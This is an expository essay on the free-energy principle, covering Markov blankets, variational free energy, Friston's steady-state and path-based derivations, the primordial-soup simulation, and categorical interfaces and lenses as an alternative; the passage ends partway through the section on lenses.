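# Explicit compositional interfaces and Markov-blanket derivations of the free-energy principle

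## What the free-energy principle, Markov blankets and interfaces are

The free-energy principle is a proposal about physical systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators published a first version in 2006 as a theory of the brain. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued more generally that any system behind the right kind of statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, will look as if it forms beliefs about the world outside and acts on them. More recently, researchers using category theory (the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine) have also studied agents and their boundaries, but they write the boundary into the model at the start, as an explicit interface.

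A bacterium in a sugar solution constantly exchanges water and nutrients with its surroundings through its membrane, and the same physical laws govern the molecules on both sides. The equations of motion for all those molecules would contain no term for the bacterium, yet the bacterium is plainly distinct from the water. Pointing to the membrane only partly explains this distinction, because the membrane is also made of molecules, and we still need to explain why those molecules count as a boundary.

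Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, use a bacterium to illustrate the division into internal, external and blanket states. Internal states, $\mu$, describe the cell's interior, including the cytoplasm and ribosomes. External states, $\eta$, describe the environment. Blanket states, $b$, describe the membrane and the flagella, the whip-like filaments that propel the cell. They consist of sensory states $s$, which the environment acts on directly, and active states $a$, which it does not, so $b = (s, a)$. Sugar affects the receptors, which affect the cell's chemistry. The chemistry makes the flagella turn, which moves the cell to a place with more or less sugar.

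*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) places the Markov blanket in state space, the abstract space with one dimension for each variable. The blanket need not be a surface in ordinary space, though the paper notes that it sometimes coincides with a physical wall, as it does for a cell.

### Noisy motion and the steady-state density

The free-energy argument begins with the whole scene, bacterium and solution together, as a random dynamical system:

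$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x = (\eta, s, a, \mu)$ collects every variable, $f$ gives the direction and speed with which the variables tend to move from each state, and the noise represents fast random fluctuations. The noise makes the system's exact path unpredictable, but the probability density over its states changes deterministically, and for many systems it eventually stops changing. A density that the dynamics leave unchanged is called a steady-state density.

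For example, let $x$ be the amount by which the concentration of some molecule in the cell departs from its usual level. Suppose the cell's chemistry pulls it back at a rate $-kx$ and the noise has variance $2\Gamma$. The concentration never stops changing, but from any starting point the probability density of $x$ settles into a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\Gamma/k$, so a stronger pull makes the curve narrower and stronger noise makes it wider.

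A steady state also need not be an equilibrium. Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cup of coffee and cream. Once the cream has spread evenly through a still cup, the mixture is at equilibrium, and a film of it would look the same in reverse. If somebody keeps stirring in one direction, the concentrations still do not change, but the liquid circulates, so a film of it would look different in reverse. The free-energy literature calls this circulating part of the motion solenoidal flow. A living cell is like the stirred cup because it needs a constant supply of energy to remain as it is.

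In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) define a thing by statistical independence between its inside and its outside. Independence is a property of a probability density, and if the density changes from moment to moment, the thing may exist only for a moment. They therefore look for a steady state, in which the density does not change over time. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the theory takes such a density as an axiom and does not explain how a system reaches it. A real bacterium grows, divides and dies, so the axiom can hold only roughly and for a while. Ramstead and colleagues favour a version of the principle that describes whole trajectories and does not assume a steady state.

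### Pearl's Markov blanket

The independence in question is conditional. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given a third, $Z$, if someone who already knows $Z$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $X$. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)$$

for every value $z$ that has a positive probability. The Markov blanket of a variable is then a set of other variables which, once known, makes it independent of everything else. Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run into each variable from the variables on which it directly depends.

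The smallest useful network is a chain of three variables, $\eta \to b \to \mu$, where $\eta$ is sugar outside the cell, $b$ is a receptor in the membrane and $\mu$ is a chemical switch inside. The receptor's blanket consists of both its neighbours, and the switch's blanket is the receptor alone. As an invented example, suppose sugar is plentiful 75 per cent of the time. The receptor is bound with probability 0.9 when sugar is plentiful and 0.1 when it is scarce. The switch is on with probability 0.8 when the receptor is bound and 0.2 when it is not. Given only that the switch is on, the probability of plentiful sugar rises from 0.75 to about 0.90. Given that the receptor is unbound, the probability is 0.25 whether the switch is on or off.

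Blankets are harder to identify in a general network than in a chain. Pearl and colleagues show that a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects are together enough to form one. The other causes are included because knowing an effect can make its causes dependent on each other. Suppose a toxin can also occupy the receptor. Even if sugar and toxin are otherwise unrelated, once an observer knows that the receptor is occupied, finding toxin in the water makes sugar a less likely explanation. The sugar's blanket must therefore include the toxin.

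For the free-energy argument, the same kind of independence must hold between the inside and the outside of the cell in the steady-state density:

$$p(\eta, b, \mu) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)\, p(b)$$

The bacterium and its environment form a loop, which Pearl's diagrams do not contain. Researchers disagree about whether "Markov blanket" has the same meaning when applied to the bacterium as it does in those diagrams.

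### Variational free energy

Now suppose that the bacterium's internal states somehow carry a probability distribution $q(\eta)$ over what is outside. A good $q$ would match $p(\eta \mid b)$, the distribution that Bayes' rule yields given the state of the blanket (the posterior). With many hidden variables the exact calculation is hopeless, because it requires a sum over every possible state of the world. Statisticians get round this by adjusting $q$ so as to lower a single number, the variational free energy:

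$$F = -\ln p(b) + \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\eta) \,\|\, p(\eta \mid b)\,\big]$$

The term $-\ln p(b)$ is the surprisal of the blanket state, which is near zero for a common state and large for a rare one. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average of $\ln q(\eta) - \ln p(\eta \mid b)$ under $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals the posterior and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never less than the surprisal. $F$ can be computed without the unavailable posterior because it also equals the average of $\ln q(\eta) - \ln p(\eta, b)$ under $q$. This form replaces the posterior with the joint distribution of causes and observations, which is called the generative model.

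In the chain above, sugar is a hidden variable with two states. The receptor is unbound with probability $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$, so the surprisal of finding it unbound is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Given an unbound receptor, the posterior probability of plentiful sugar is $0.075 / 0.3 = 0.25$. For this observation, three candidate beliefs score as follows.

| Belief that sugar is plentiful | KL term | Free energy |
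|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the prior, not updated) | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.20 |

No belief $q$ can bring the free energy below 1.20 while the receptor stays unbound, but a change in the blanket can. If the cell swims to where sugar binds the receptor, which is bound 70 per cent of the time, the surprisal drops to $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$. In the free-energy reading, the change in $q$ corresponds to perception and the swim to action, and both lower the free energy.

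Surprisal measures rarity, though, not harm. Swimming towards sugar lowers free energy in this example only because we assumed the bacterium is usually near sugar. If the 75 and 25 per cent were swapped, swimming towards plain water would lower it instead. Ramstead and colleagues accept this consequence and read the steady-state density as a description of what the system appears to prefer.

Friston and colleagues count the internal states as part of the evidence, so their formula has $p(b, \mu)$ where the one above has $p(b)$. They also warn that variational free energy is not the free energy of thermodynamics. Both can be written as an expected energy minus an entropy, which explains the name, but the entropy in variational free energy is that of the belief $q$ about the outside, not that of the molecules inside. *Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022) derives the same split into divergence and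 surprisal in the language of category theory, so Friston's school and the compositional modellers use the same quantity.

### A principle about physics and a method for modelling agents

Active inference is a modelling method, so it differs in kind from the free-energy principle, although authors often discuss the two together. A researcher who applies it to the bacterium assumes from the outset that the cell is an agent, writes a generative model that links sugar to receptor readings, specifies how the cell's beliefs change and how it selects actions, and compares the simulated swimming with real swimming. If they disagree, that model is wrong. Millidge and colleagues therefore class active inference as a process theory, which turns the abstract principle into concrete algorithms.

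The free-energy principle is a statement about physical systems and does not assume an agent. Friston and colleagues state its guiding question as "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare the principle with the principle of least action in mechanics, which provides what is needed to simulate a ball's flight but not instructions for throwing one. They hold that the free-energy principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. It describes "things" under a particular definition of the word, and it yields a testable theory only when someone commits to a specific generative model. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this position almost word for word.

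Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. If an active-inference model describes well how animals forage, that supports the model, and the model would still be good if the physical argument failed. This is easy to miss because "active inference" has more than one meaning. In 2013, Friston used it for what every system with a blanket appears to do, while Ramstead and colleagues tie it to active states that follow a path of least "expected free energy", a related quantity defined over future observations.

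### The boundary claim and the inference claim

Friston's 2013 argument has two parts, and most of the later controversy concerns one or the other. The first is the boundary claim, that physical dynamics produce a partition into internal, blanket and external states. He observes that many forces have a short range. He argues that distant parts of a system therefore cannot influence each other directly, so their states must be conditionally independent, and whatever lies between them forms a Markov blanket. He considers this almost inevitable, though not universal. A cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, but he thinks a candle flame cannot have one, because the flux of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost as soon as it forms.

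The inference claim takes the partition as given and holds that internal states will then appear to minimise free energy, and so look as if they infer the external ones. Logically, either the partition claim or the inference claim could hold without the other. A modeller might draw the boundary around the bacterium by hand, without deriving it from physics, and still find that the inference claim holds for that partition. Or the membrane might be a genuine Markov blanket while the chemistry inside it does nothing that counts as inference.

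Even together, both halves may not explain what makes something an agent. Millidge and colleagues point out that the mathematics is symmetrical between inside and outside, so if the bacterium infers the sugar solution, the sugar solution also infers the bacterium. The conditional independence is the same if the two labels are swapped. Some further fact about the bacterium must therefore make it the agent and the solution its environment.

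### Interfaces

An interface is a much simpler object, a list of what can come out of a system and what can go in. A vending machine takes in coins and button presses and gives out cans and change. For the bacterium, a modeller might declare two outputs (swim straight or tumble) and two inputs (receptor bound or unbound). In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) writes the simplest kind of interface as a pair of sets, one of outputs and one of inputs, and presents interfaces in general as an abstraction of the Markov blanket. The list contains no probabilities, forces or steady states. Different kinds of system can also share an interface, so a living cell, a simulation and a small robot could all have the bacterium's.

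Explicit interfaces are attractive because they can describe how systems combine and change. Smithe argues that existing versions of active inference have no standard way to model a person who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car, because they suit agents whose blankets never change. Even closing one's eyes changes which inputs one can receive. Smithe's richer interfaces, built from polynomials, let the possible inputs depend on the system's current configuration. This fits Smithe's *Polynomial Life*, which describes sensations as impinging on a body's surface and actions as changes in its shape.

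All this flexibility begins with a declaration. Whoever writes down the bacterium's inputs and outputs has already decided that there is a bacterium.

Friston's school also makes such decisions. *Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its outer membrane, the plasmalemma, and treats this as settled by biology. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines the blanket as a set of states "that we use to stipulatively individuate a system". Ramstead and colleagues also call their starting point stipulative, but they stipulate the meaning of "thing" and leave open which parts of the world count as things. Should a theory derive the boundary between the bacterium and the water from the physics, should a modeller declare it in advance, or is it always just a choice of description?

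## Deriving agents from Markov blankets in physical dynamics

Friston and his collaborators want to derive the boundary between agent and environment from the physics. If the argument works, the equations of motion for the whole sugar solution contain the bacterium as a group of variables that everything else affects only through a blanket. The same equations can then be rearranged to describe the group as holding beliefs about sugar. The argument has had several versions since 2013, with different assumptions and conclusions. Its core is easiest to follow in the version that assumes a steady state.

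### From equations of motion to inference

The derivation begins by restricting which of the external, sensory, active and internal states may drive which:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot s &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot a &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
\dot\mu &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}$$

The $\omega$ terms are independent noise. Internal states do not appear in the first two lines, and external states do not appear in the last two, so sugar cannot directly affect the chemistry inside, and the chemistry cannot directly move the sugar.

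A system satisfies the coupling condition if, in its equations of motion, internal and external states do not drive each other directly. It satisfies the blanket condition if internal and external states are independent given the blanket in the steady-state density. Friston treated the two conditions as going together in 2013, although a restriction on the equations of motion is not obviously equivalent to one on the steady-state density.

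The next move rewrites the motion in terms of the steady-state density. Let $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$ be the surprisal of a state of the whole scene. Then

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x)$$

with some correction terms if $Q$ and $\Gamma$ vary from place to place. Physicists call this a Helmholtz decomposition. The gradient $\nabla\Im$ points towards rarer states. The matrix $\Gamma$ is half the covariance of the noise, and the term $-\Gamma\nabla\Im$ carries the system back towards common states. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric, which makes $Q\nabla\Im$ perpendicular to the gradient, so this part of the motion runs along a contour of equal probability. It is the solenoidal flow. Friston compares the two parts together to walking up a winding mountain path (his landscape is $\ln p$, so he goes up where $\Im$ goes down).

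The decomposition holds because noise constantly spreads the density out, so the density stays the same only if the deterministic motion gathers it back in at the same rate. In the earlier example, the cell's chemistry pulls the molecule's concentration back at a rate $-kx$, and the steady state is a bell curve with variance $\Gamma/k$. The surprisal is $kx^2/2\Gamma$ plus a constant, its gradient is $kx/\Gamma$, and multiplying by $-\Gamma$ gives back $-kx$. Here $Q$ is zero because a single variable cannot circulate.

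Now apply this to the internal states. If no circulation mixes them with the other variables,

$$f_\mu(s, a, \mu) = (Q_{\mu\mu} - \Gamma_{\mu\mu})\,\nabla_\mu \Im(\eta, s, a, \mu)$$

Something looks wrong, because $\eta$ appears on the right and not on the left. Friston noticed this too. The internal states seem to move as if they knew where they were relative to external states that cannot reach them. He resolves the puzzle by averaging. The surprisal splits into $\Im(s,a,\mu)$ and $\Im(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)$. Averaged over the external states, the gradient of the second part is zero, because the probabilities of the different values of $\eta$ add up to one whatever $\mu$ is. The left side is the same for every $\eta$, so averaging does not change it. Hence

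$$f_\mu = (Q_{\mu\mu} - \Gamma_{\mu\mu})\,\nabla_\mu \Im(s, a, \mu), \qquad f_a = (Q_{aa} - \Gamma_{aa})\,\nabla_a \Im(s, a, \mu)$$

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) generalises the averaging step to any subset of variables and calls the result the marginal flow lemma. The lemma also has terms for circulation between groups of variables, and the two simple equations above are correct only if those terms vanish.

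Beliefs come in last. Let each internal state $\mu$ stand for a probability distribution $q_\mu(\eta)$ over what is outside, rather as the height of a column of mercury stands for a temperature. The free energy of that belief is

$$F(s,a,\mu) = \Im(s,a,\mu) + \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)\,\big]$$

If $q_\mu$ equals the posterior, $F$ equals $\Im$ and can replace it in the equations for $f_\mu$ and $f_a$. This substitution is the free energy lemma. It leaves the motion unchanged, but a statistician who saw only the new equation would take it for an algorithm for approximate Bayesian inference. In this sense, the bacterium looks as if it infers the sugar.

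The derivation depends on $q_\mu$ equalling the posterior. In 2013 Friston argued that the averaged flow leaves no gradient for the divergence between them, so the divergence must be at its minimum and the two distributions must be equal. But a zero gradient does not imply zero divergence, because the divergence could have the same positive value everywhere. Later versions of the derivation obtain the equality in other ways.

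The view appeals to its proponents because it assumes so little. Random motion, a steady state and a restriction on coupling are ordinary physics, and all can be described without reference to minds or purposes. Friston had earlier argued that systems that fail to minimise free energy would disperse and so could not exist, an argument he concedes was somewhat tautological. In 2013 he argued instead that anything that exists, in the sense of having a blanket and a steady state, will appear to minimise free energy. Over a long time, average surprisal is the entropy of the blanket and internal states, so active states that keep surprisal low will appear to hold the system together.

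### The primordial soup

None of this shows that physical systems satisfy the coupling condition. Friston's main evidence, apart from his argument about short-range forces, is a simulation he calls a primordial soup.

The soup contains 128 subsystems, which Friston likens to large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Subsystems within one unit of each other affect each other's electrochemistry through a local average. They also repel each other strongly at close range, and a weaker force attracts them if their third electrochemical variables agree. Viscosity slows them down, and a pull towards the centre keeps the soup from drifting apart. Friston made most subsystems fast and a few slow. He also prevented a random third of the subsystems, which he calls functionally closed, from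 influencing the electrochemistry of others.

He ran the simulation for 2,048 simulated seconds, in about a million steps of 1/512 of a second. With some parameter values the soup never settled, and with others it froze into something like a crystal. With most values it settled after about 1,000 seconds into a cluster in which neighbouring subsystems kept jostling and occasionally shot a pair out to the edge.

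To find a blanket, Friston built a matrix $A$ that recorded which subsystems had been close enough to interact at any time in the last 256 seconds. From this he computed

$$B = A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A$$

$B$ identifies the blanket of any chosen set of subsystems by Pearl's rule for networks. Its leading eigenvector gives each subsystem a score for how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight subsystems with the highest scores as the internal states and used $B$ to find their blanket. He then divided the blanket into sensory and active subsystems according to whether external subsystems influenced them. He counted 82 external subsystems, which leaves 38 for the blanket.

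The eight internal subsystems were close together, surrounded by the blanket. The active subsystems lay beneath the sensory ones, which reminded Friston of a cytoskeleton supporting a cell's surface. The functionally closed subsystems all ended up at the periphery, and none became internal in any run.

He then tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the eight internal subsystems over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns and checked whether a linear combination of them could predict the movement of each external subsystem. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real relationship. Five of the 82 external subsystems scored higher than the best score in the reversed data, and the best predicted was the one furthest away. Friston gives the probability of this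 happening by chance as 0.00052. For 82 independent trials, each with a 1 in 82 chance of success, that is the probability of more than five successes, whereas the probability of five or more is about 0.0034. The result is still significant after this correction, but the calculation treats the subsystems as independent, and they affect each other's movement.

Finally, he damaged the soup by stopping one type of subsystem at a time from influencing its neighbours' electrochemistry. When he did this to the active subsystems, the soup expelled them and the sensory subsystems moved inwards. Damaged sensory subsystems drifted away, and damaged internal subsystems migrated out through their own blanket. The undamaged cluster kept its shape over the same 512 seconds.

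This last comparison is the most persuasive part, because the cluster was not programmed to persist and its persistence depends on the interactions inside it. The blanket is less of a discovery, because Friston identified it from the list of contacts, and some set of neighbours will separate any eight subsystems from the rest unless everything touches everything else. He also chose the number eight. He did not estimate the steady-state density or check that inside and outside were independent given the blanket, so the soup bears much more on the coupling condition than on the blanket condition. The prediction test shows that inside and outside are related, which is necessary for inference but not sufficient.

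Friston accepts that his blanket is one of many. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells, and by the lemma the states inside each blanket would appear to perform inference. He conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, those that change least, but notes that a petrified stone's blanket would also have low entropy.

In 2019 he built the nesting of blankets into the theory. At each move to a larger scale, internal states drop out, and the slowly changing blanket states make up larger things with blankets of their own. He illustrates this by zooming in from a solar system to a planet, then to a city, its commuters, their brains and their neurons. He argues that if the nesting continues downward without end, the theory never has to specify what a thing is ultimately made of, though it still needs a blanket at each level.

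### Which internal state carries the belief?

In the 2013 lemma, the current internal state $\mu$ encodes the bacterium's belief about the sugar. This is hard to reconcile with the blanket condition. If internal and external states are independent given the blanket, the posterior $p(\eta \mid s,a,\mu)$ equals $p(\eta \mid s,a)$ and depends only on the blanket. But the chemistry inside the bacterium is noisy, so the same receptor reading occurs with many different internal states. These states can all encode the correct posterior only if they all encode the same belief.

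Friston's 2019 monograph therefore reassigns the belief to the expected or most likely internal state for a given blanket state, which changes the claim from one about a system's motion to one about its typical behaviour. This expected state is an average over many occasions when the blanket is in the given state, and an individual bacterium's internal state will usually be near it.

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, turned the revised idea into theorems. They assume a steady-state density that is Gaussian and satisfies the blanket condition. The motion that produces it may be complicated and nonlinear. Their smallest example has one external, one blanket and one internal variable, with the precision matrix $\Pi$ (the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$):

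$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -0.5 & 0.25 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.25 & -0.5 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows and columns are ordered $\eta, b, \mu$. The zeros in the corners of $\Pi$ are the blanket condition. The corresponding entries of $\Sigma$ are 0.25, so inside and outside are correlated overall, but their covariance given $b$ is $0.25 - (-0.5)(-0.5)/1 = 0$.

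Given a blanket state $b$, the expected external state is $\Sigma_{\eta b}\Sigma_b^{-1} b = -0.5b$, and the expected internal state is also $-0.5b$. Da Costa and colleagues look for a function $\sigma$, the synchronisation map, that takes the expected internal state to the expected external state for every $b$. Here it is $\sigma(\mu) = \mu$.

The map is more informative if the link between the internal state and the blanket varies. The top row of the table below is their example, and the other rows change only the entry $\Pi_{\mu b}$. The last column uses their formulas to calculate the average KL divergence, in nats, of the belief encoded by the *actual* internal state from the posterior.

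| $\Pi_{\mu b}$ | Expected internal state at $b = 1$ | Expected external state at $b = 1$ | Synchronisation map | Average divergence of the actual state's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | $\sigma(\mu) = \mu$ | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | $\sigma(\mu) = 2\mu$ | 2 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.5 | $\sigma(\mu) = 100\mu$ | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | none | – |

When $\Pi_{\mu b}$ is zero, the expected internal state is zero for every blanket state, while the expected external state still varies with the blanket, so no function can recover the expected external state from the expected internal state. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in general, a map from expected internal states to expected external states exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Equivalently, $\Sigma_{\eta b}$ must send to zero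 every vector that $\Sigma_{\mu b}$ sends to zero.

They argue that the condition is easy to meet. If the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket and the entries of $\Pi_{\mu b}$ are random, it holds with probability one. With fewer internal dimensions, it can easily fail. For example, a cell might have one receptor for sugar, another for a toxin, and a single internal variable that responds to the sum of their signals. A sugar signal and a toxin signal of equal strength then produce the same expected internal state, although they are evidence of different surroundings. To meet the condition, the expected internal state must differ between blanket states that are evidence of different surroundings.

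The existence condition also holds in the third row of the table, so a map exists and the expected internal state encodes the posterior perfectly. But that expected state moves by only 0.005 when the blanket moves by 1, while the actual internal state fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A belief read off the cell's chemistry at one moment would therefore be meaningless. The theorem guarantees that the average internal state encodes the posterior, but it does not limit how far individual states deviate from that average.

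Given the map, each internal state encodes a Gaussian belief centred on $\sigma(\mu)$ with the posterior's own variance. The expected internal state then minimises free energy at every moment, more or less by construction. This differs from the 2013 claim that internal states flow down a free energy gradient. When Da Costa and colleagues simulated the response to a surprising blanket state, free energy averaged over many runs fell as the system relaxed. Solenoidal flow can make it rise again temporarily, and in a system without noise it oscillates indefinitely. They also note that their condition on the density allows internal and external states to drive each other directly, so in 2021 the blanket condition no longer substituted for the coupling condition.

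The same treatment extends to action. With the blanket split into $s$ and $a$, the expected active and internal states minimise a quadratic cost that measures how far $s$, $a$ and $\mu$ are from a set point. Engineers would call this a feedback controller. If the sensory signal comes with its integral and derivative, the result resembles PID control, which more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers use. Some biologists have also used PID control to explain how bacteria swim towards food. In this reading, the steady-state density determines both the set point and the strength of the corrections.

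### Blankets over whole paths

The versions so far all need a steady state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) drops this assumption. It assigns probabilities to whole paths over an interval of time, whereas the earlier versions assigned them to states. The equations of motion must stay fixed over the interval, and the noise must be Gaussian and smooth, so that a path has a position, velocity, acceleration and so on at each moment. The surprisal of a path then measures how much noise the system would have needed to follow it. The most likely path, called the path of least action, is the one the system follows when the noise is zero throughout.

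Their independence claim is

$$(\vec\eta \perp \vec\mu) \mid \vec s, \vec a$$

where the arrows denote whole paths. Given the complete history of the sensory and active states over the interval, the complete history of the internal states carries no further information about the complete history of the external states.

This does not imply that the current internal state is independent of the current external state given the current blanket state. Suppose the receptor is unbound now, but chemical activity inside is still high because sugar bound the receptor a second ago. That activity is evidence of nearby sugar that the receptor's current state does not provide. Someone with the receptor's full record would learn nothing more about the sugar from the chemical activity.

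The independence of paths follows quite directly from the coupling condition. Each path corresponds to a sequence of noise values. The noise on $\eta$ and $s$ depends only on the paths of $\eta$, $s$ and $a$, because $\mu$ is absent from those equations, and the noise on $a$ and $\mu$ depends only on the paths of $s$, $a$ and $\mu$. Since the noise terms are independent, the probability of the whole history is the product of one factor without $\vec\mu$ and another without $\vec\eta$, provided the starting values factorise in the same way. The paths of $\eta$ and $\mu$ are therefore conditionally independent given those of $s$ and $a$. No comparably short argument leads from the coupling condition to independence in a steady-state density, so the newer version is clearly stronger on this point.

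For inference, the derivation also requires that different blanket paths always have different most likely internal paths. The most likely internal path then identifies the blanket path, and through it the posterior over external paths. Friston and colleagues *define* the belief $q_{\vec\mu}(\vec\eta)$ as this posterior, so the divergence is zero, free energy equals surprisal, and the most likely internal path minimises both. They accurately describe the proof as "straightforward by construction".

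They refer back to the 2021 result for how often the condition holds in linear systems. For nonlinear systems they offer only a plausibility argument, that many maps between spaces of continuous paths never send two different paths to the same place, so many systems should qualify. But a cell fails the condition if it retains no trace of some difference in its receptor's history, and this kind of forgetting seems common.

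Active states need something stronger still. For their most likely paths to descend free energy as well, external paths must be independent of active and internal paths together, given the *sensory* paths alone:

$$(\vec\eta \perp (\vec a, \vec\mu)) \mid \vec s$$

Friston and colleagues obtain this by letting the noise on the system's own states go to zero. The sensory path then determines what the system does, so given that path, the system's behavior is independent of everything else. They call such systems conservative particles and suggest that all large objects approximate them, because fluctuations average out at large scales. But a bacterium is small enough for collisions with water molecules to keep knocking it off course, so the half of the principle that concerns action applies to it only in a description coarse enough to average out the effects of these collisions.

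The vanishing noise also bears on the problem that the sugar solution seemed to infer the bacterium as much as the bacterium inferred the solution. Friston and colleagues argue that if the system has almost no noise and its surroundings have plenty, only the system will appear to seek out preferred sensations and reduce its uncertainty. This answers the symmetry problem, but it makes agency depend on where the noise is, and a pebble in a stream is also large and has little noise compared with its surroundings. They exclude some such cases by requiring active states, which internal states can influence. A system without active states may still count as inferring, but an outside observer could not detect it.

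They also distinguish systems whose active states do not directly influence their internal states. These "strange particles" can learn what they have done only through their senses, so they have beliefs about their own actions as well as about the world. A fish of this kind would believe that the water was carrying it to food, without registering that it was swimming, and its movements would make the belief come true. Simulations built on this scheme have produced handwriting, and eye movements that search a picture for informative features. The modellers wrote the generative models themselves, so the simulations demonstrate active inference as a modelling method but leave open whether such models arise from physics alone.

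### What recent restatements derive and assume

Friston's collaborators now mostly regard the path-based version as the correct one. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, a reply to a technical critique, Sakthivadivel (2022) conceded that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems and conjectured that the path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power. Da Costa writes in his 2023 thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, that since the 2021 paper it has become clear that a blanket over trajectories is the proper definition of a boundary. He hopes to rescue the earlier results by showing that large nonlinear systems with a blanket over paths usually also have one over states, a conjecture that has been only partly demonstrated. Ramstead and colleagues add that work on the path-based version continued throughout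 the period when the state-based version got most of the attention.

*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, still derives the principle from a nonequilibrium steady state and applies free energy minimisation to the most likely internal state given the blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) instead states that the blanket applies to paths, not to steady-state distributions. It also uses the statistics of a blanket's paths to define types of object, so two systems are of the same type if their blankets behave alike. Under this definition, an object's type depends on its environment, because the environment affects how the blanket behaves.

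The path version assumes a partition, then derives independence from its couplings, and from that independence a description in terms of inference. Friston and colleagues define a particle as a partition with the right couplings whose most likely internal paths encode beliefs about external ones, and they hold that researchers can test for those couplings by comparing statistical models of recorded data. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists the Markov blanket among the principle's assumptions, alongside the assumption that the system stays within a restricted region of its state space. The blanket assumption identifies one part of the larger system as an agent. Reasons to expect real matter to divide itself up in this way must come from elsewhere, such as Friston's argument from short-range forces and the behaviour of his soup.

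## Stipulating the boundary as an interface

In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe has the modeller declare the agent's boundary as an interface instead of trying to derive it from physics. The modeller then defines everything else about the agent in terms of that interface. Smithe takes the mathematics from categorical systems theory, the study of how systems connect, particularly from a draft textbook by David Jaz Myers.

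Physicists usually isolate the system they study, which is often impossible with living things. Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a cell, which will die without its surroundings. A theory of such systems has to specify how their surroundings can affect them. The Topos Institute's introductory essay *Categorical systems theory* (2021) recommends strictly separating what happens inside a system from its interface. Systems should interact only through their interfaces, as they already do in hardware and software engineering, because otherwise it becomes very hard to predict what a combination of them will do.

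The essay illustrates the benefit with functions. The formula $f(x) = 1/(1-x^2)$ and the constant function $h(x) = 1$ cause no trouble separately, but feeding the output of $h$ into $f$ gives $1/0$. Category theorists avoid this problem by making the permitted inputs and outputs part of the definition of a function. Anyone can then check, without looking at the formulas, whether two functions fit together, much as a compiler checks data types before a program runs. An interface allows the same check for systems whose states change over time.

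### Machines and wirings

Consider a room with a heater and a thermometer that has only two readings. Its interface is a pair $(O, I)$, where $O = \{\text{cold}, \text{warm}\}$ is the set of outputs and $I = \{\text{heat}, \text{idle}\}$ is the set of inputs. The interface does not determine how the room responds to an input. For that we need a system on the interface, and the simplest kind is a Moore machine, which has a set $S$ of states and two functions:

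$$\vartheta_o : S \to O, \qquad \vartheta^u : S \times I \to S$$

The output map $\vartheta_o$ computes the output from the current state, and the update map $\vartheta^u$ computes the next state from the current state and the input. Let the room have three states: freezing, chilly and cosy. The thermometer reads cold when the room is freezing or chilly, and warm when it is cosy. Heating moves the room one step up this scale and idling moves it one step down, except that a cosy room stays cosy when heated and a freezing room stays freezing when idling.

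Many other machines fit the same interface, including a detailed simulation with a thousand temperatures and a box that ignores its inputs and always displays "cold".

To build something larger, we need a way to wire one interface into another. Suppose the hallway has a lamp that can be red or green, so $P = \{\text{red}, \text{green}\}$, and a master switch, so $J = \{\text{on}, \text{off}\}$. A lens from $(O, I)$ to $(P, J)$ is a pair of functions:

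$$\varphi_1 : O \to P, \qquad \varphi^\sharp : O \times J \to I$$

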